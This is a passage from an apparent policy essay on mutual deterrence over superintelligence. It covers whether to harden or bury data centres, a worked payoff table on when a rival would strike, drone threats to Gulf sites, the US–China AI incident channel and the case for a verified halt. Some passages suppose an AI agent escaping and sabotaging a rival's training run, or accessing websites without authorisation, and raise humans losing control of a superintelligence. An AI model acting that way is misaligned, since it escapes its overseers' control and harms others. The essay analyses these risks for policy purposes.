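An American company could avoid the problem by training its best models at home. Brookings notes that computers that answer users' queries work better near those users, while training can happen almost anywhere. It recommends deciding which kinds of work belong in which countries, and warns that the United States could have to defend large AI sites abroad. Building frontier sites abroad could also make a rival's threat to bomb them easier to believe, because the rival might think it less dangerous to bomb an American company's data centre in the Gulf than one in Texas.

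### The case for staying exposed

If the United States and China copied the Emirati redesign, they would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres to stay vulnerable as well as remote, and compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Each side left its cities exposed because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

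The Cold War comparison depends on whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile. Strategists who opposed shielding cities generally favoured both sides protecting their missiles in silos and submarines, since there is less to gain from attacking missiles that will survive. If a data centre is like a city, its exposure restrains its owner and should be preserved. If it is like a missile, hardening it removes a temptation to attack, which is why Mazarr favours dispersed or hardened infrastructure. Mazarr's approach looks safer unless superintelligence is decisive, in which case the argument for MAIM is stronger, because a superintelligence in a bunker might let its owner disarm everyone else.

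The 1972 treaty also bound both sides, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. No similar agreement limits the defences of data centres, so a government that left its own sites exposed would have to hope that its rival did the same.

Governments may still leave data centres exposed because they are in a hurry. Hendrycks et al. estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long. Sytsma's shortest construction time for an ordinary one is 15 months, so an underground one would take roughly four to six years. That is a delay of 30 to 60 months, whereas an attack that destroyed 90% of a country's chips might set it back by about 11 months. A country in a hurry might therefore do better to build on the surface and risk being bombed. It could bury a few of its most important sites, but most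 of its chips would remain exposed to attack.

### How hardening could provoke an attack

Another drawback of slow construction is that a rival can watch the target become harder to destroy. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a project will let its owner dominate, and expects to know for certain in a year. The rival counts domination as a loss of 100 and launching an attack as a loss of 20. An attack has an 80% chance of success while the sites are exposed and a 10% chance once they are hardened. The table gives the rival's expected loss from each choice.

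| Rival's choice | Sites stay exposed | Owner hardens them within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 26 | 26 |
| Wait a year, then attack only if the danger is real | 12 | 33 |
| Never attack | 30 | 30 |

While the sites stay exposed, the rival does best by waiting, because there is a 70% chance it will find it had nothing to fear. If hardening will rule out a later attack, attacking now becomes the least bad choice, even though the project is no more dangerous than before. If the rival's suspicion were only 20%, it would hold off whether or not the sites were being hardened. These invented numbers make waiting look better than it would be in practice, since a spy agency seldom gets certain news on schedule.

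Israel faced a similar choice over Fordow, Iran's uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli attack could no longer stop its nuclear programme. Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025, and the United States had to use its heaviest bunker-busting bombs against Fordow. So hardening can create pressure to attack, but a government may resist that pressure for more than a decade.

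The risk depends on the kind of protection the owner adds. Workers can install nets and jamming equipment quickly, which leaves a rival little time to attack first, and they would do almost nothing against a great power's missiles. Burying a data centre takes years, is visible in satellite images and offers some protection against nearly any attacker.

### Everyone else with a drone

An exposed data centre is also vulnerable to attackers with no interest in preventing AI dominance. Iran said it attacked Amazon's buildings because the company was supporting the American military, so an American promise not to seek superintelligence wouldn't have protected them. In October Iran's security chief threatened to target Gulf data centres and their undersea cables if fighting resumed, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. It adds that insurance costs in the region are rising and that neither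 Amazon nor the other big cloud companies there can promise customers that the disruption won't happen again.

Martin, who wrote the council's analysis, treats this vulnerability as a danger that governments and companies should reduce. Brookings agrees but is not very optimistic about how to do so. It warns that reinforced buildings, burial, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the fence. Google, which builds data centres, funds the Brookings project through its charitable arm, but this warning does little to promote them.

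A government could try to satisfy both sides of the argument by defending its data centres against drones and intruders but not against missiles. This would protect them from most terrorists and smaller states, while a great power could still threaten them. It seems the most sensible policy for someone who accepts MAIM. The government would have to explain it to its rival, which might see the first interceptors and reasonably wonder whether bunkers would follow. But a great power can use cheap drones too, and good defences against them would push it towards missiles, which are much more likely to start a war.

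### The US–China dialogue

The two governments now have a forum where they could in principle discuss such things. At their previous attempt, in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally regards American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

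The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two measures but referred to artificial intelligence instead of super intelligence. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

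In November Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nobody has publicly defined a serious incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that it might include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are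 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel could still prevent an accidental war. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escaped and damaged an American training run. Washington might mistake this for sabotage. A prompt warning from Beijing, with technical details that American engineers could check, would give Washington a reason not to retaliate. A bare denial would be much less convincing, since a real saboteur would deny it too.

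But the channel doesn't cover the event most important to MAIM. Neither government has publicly promised to tell the other when one of its laboratories automates AI research, and it is hard to see why either would. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about where the red line is, the rival would learn from such a call that it was time to attack. A government might make the call only if it also offered to stop or to let inspectors in.

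If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Even if both sides kept to it, a president could still order an attack that an AI had planned, so the agreement would do little to reassure a country that feared being disarmed.

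Bessent also said the agreement wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear now, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up (VOA). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

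### Sabotage, bunkers or inspectors

Governments have three broad options. They can preserve mutual vulnerability, as Hendrycks and his co-authors advise, race behind better defences, or agree to stop and check that everyone has. The United States and the Emirates are drifting towards the second, which requires no trust or negotiation, and each step looks prudent to the country taking it. But if both great powers succeeded in protecting their projects, neither could stop the other's superintelligence, and each would have a stronger reason to finish first.

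MIRI compared the first and third options in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and preferred the third. Under a halt, countries stop developing frontier AI until there is good reason to think they can continue safely. MIRI wants governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI when they decide to.

A halt would leave a larger margin for error than threats of sabotage do. Under those threats, each laboratory has an incentive to work up to the line, where a small unexpected advance could carry it across. If every country stopped well before that point, a cheat would have much further to go, and the others would have more time to notice. But a halt would also make hidden projects more valuable, so it would need better inspection than MAIM does. Somebody would still have to be willing to act against a cheat.

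Inspection would also ease the dispute about hardening, because an owner could defend a data centre against drones while inspectors let the rival know what its chips were doing. Deep burial would remain a problem, because a government could expel the inspectors and keep the bunker. A halt might therefore work best with data centres that are well guarded but still within reach of a great power's missiles, which is close to the MAIM proposal.

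A halt looks politically difficult. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although after meeting Xi he said they both wanted moderate safety rules. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay on 22 November that people might not keep control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Such a law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. Washington would also have to persuade Beijing to accept the same limits and admit inspectors for a verified halt, and neither government's public account of their dialogue mentions any such effort.
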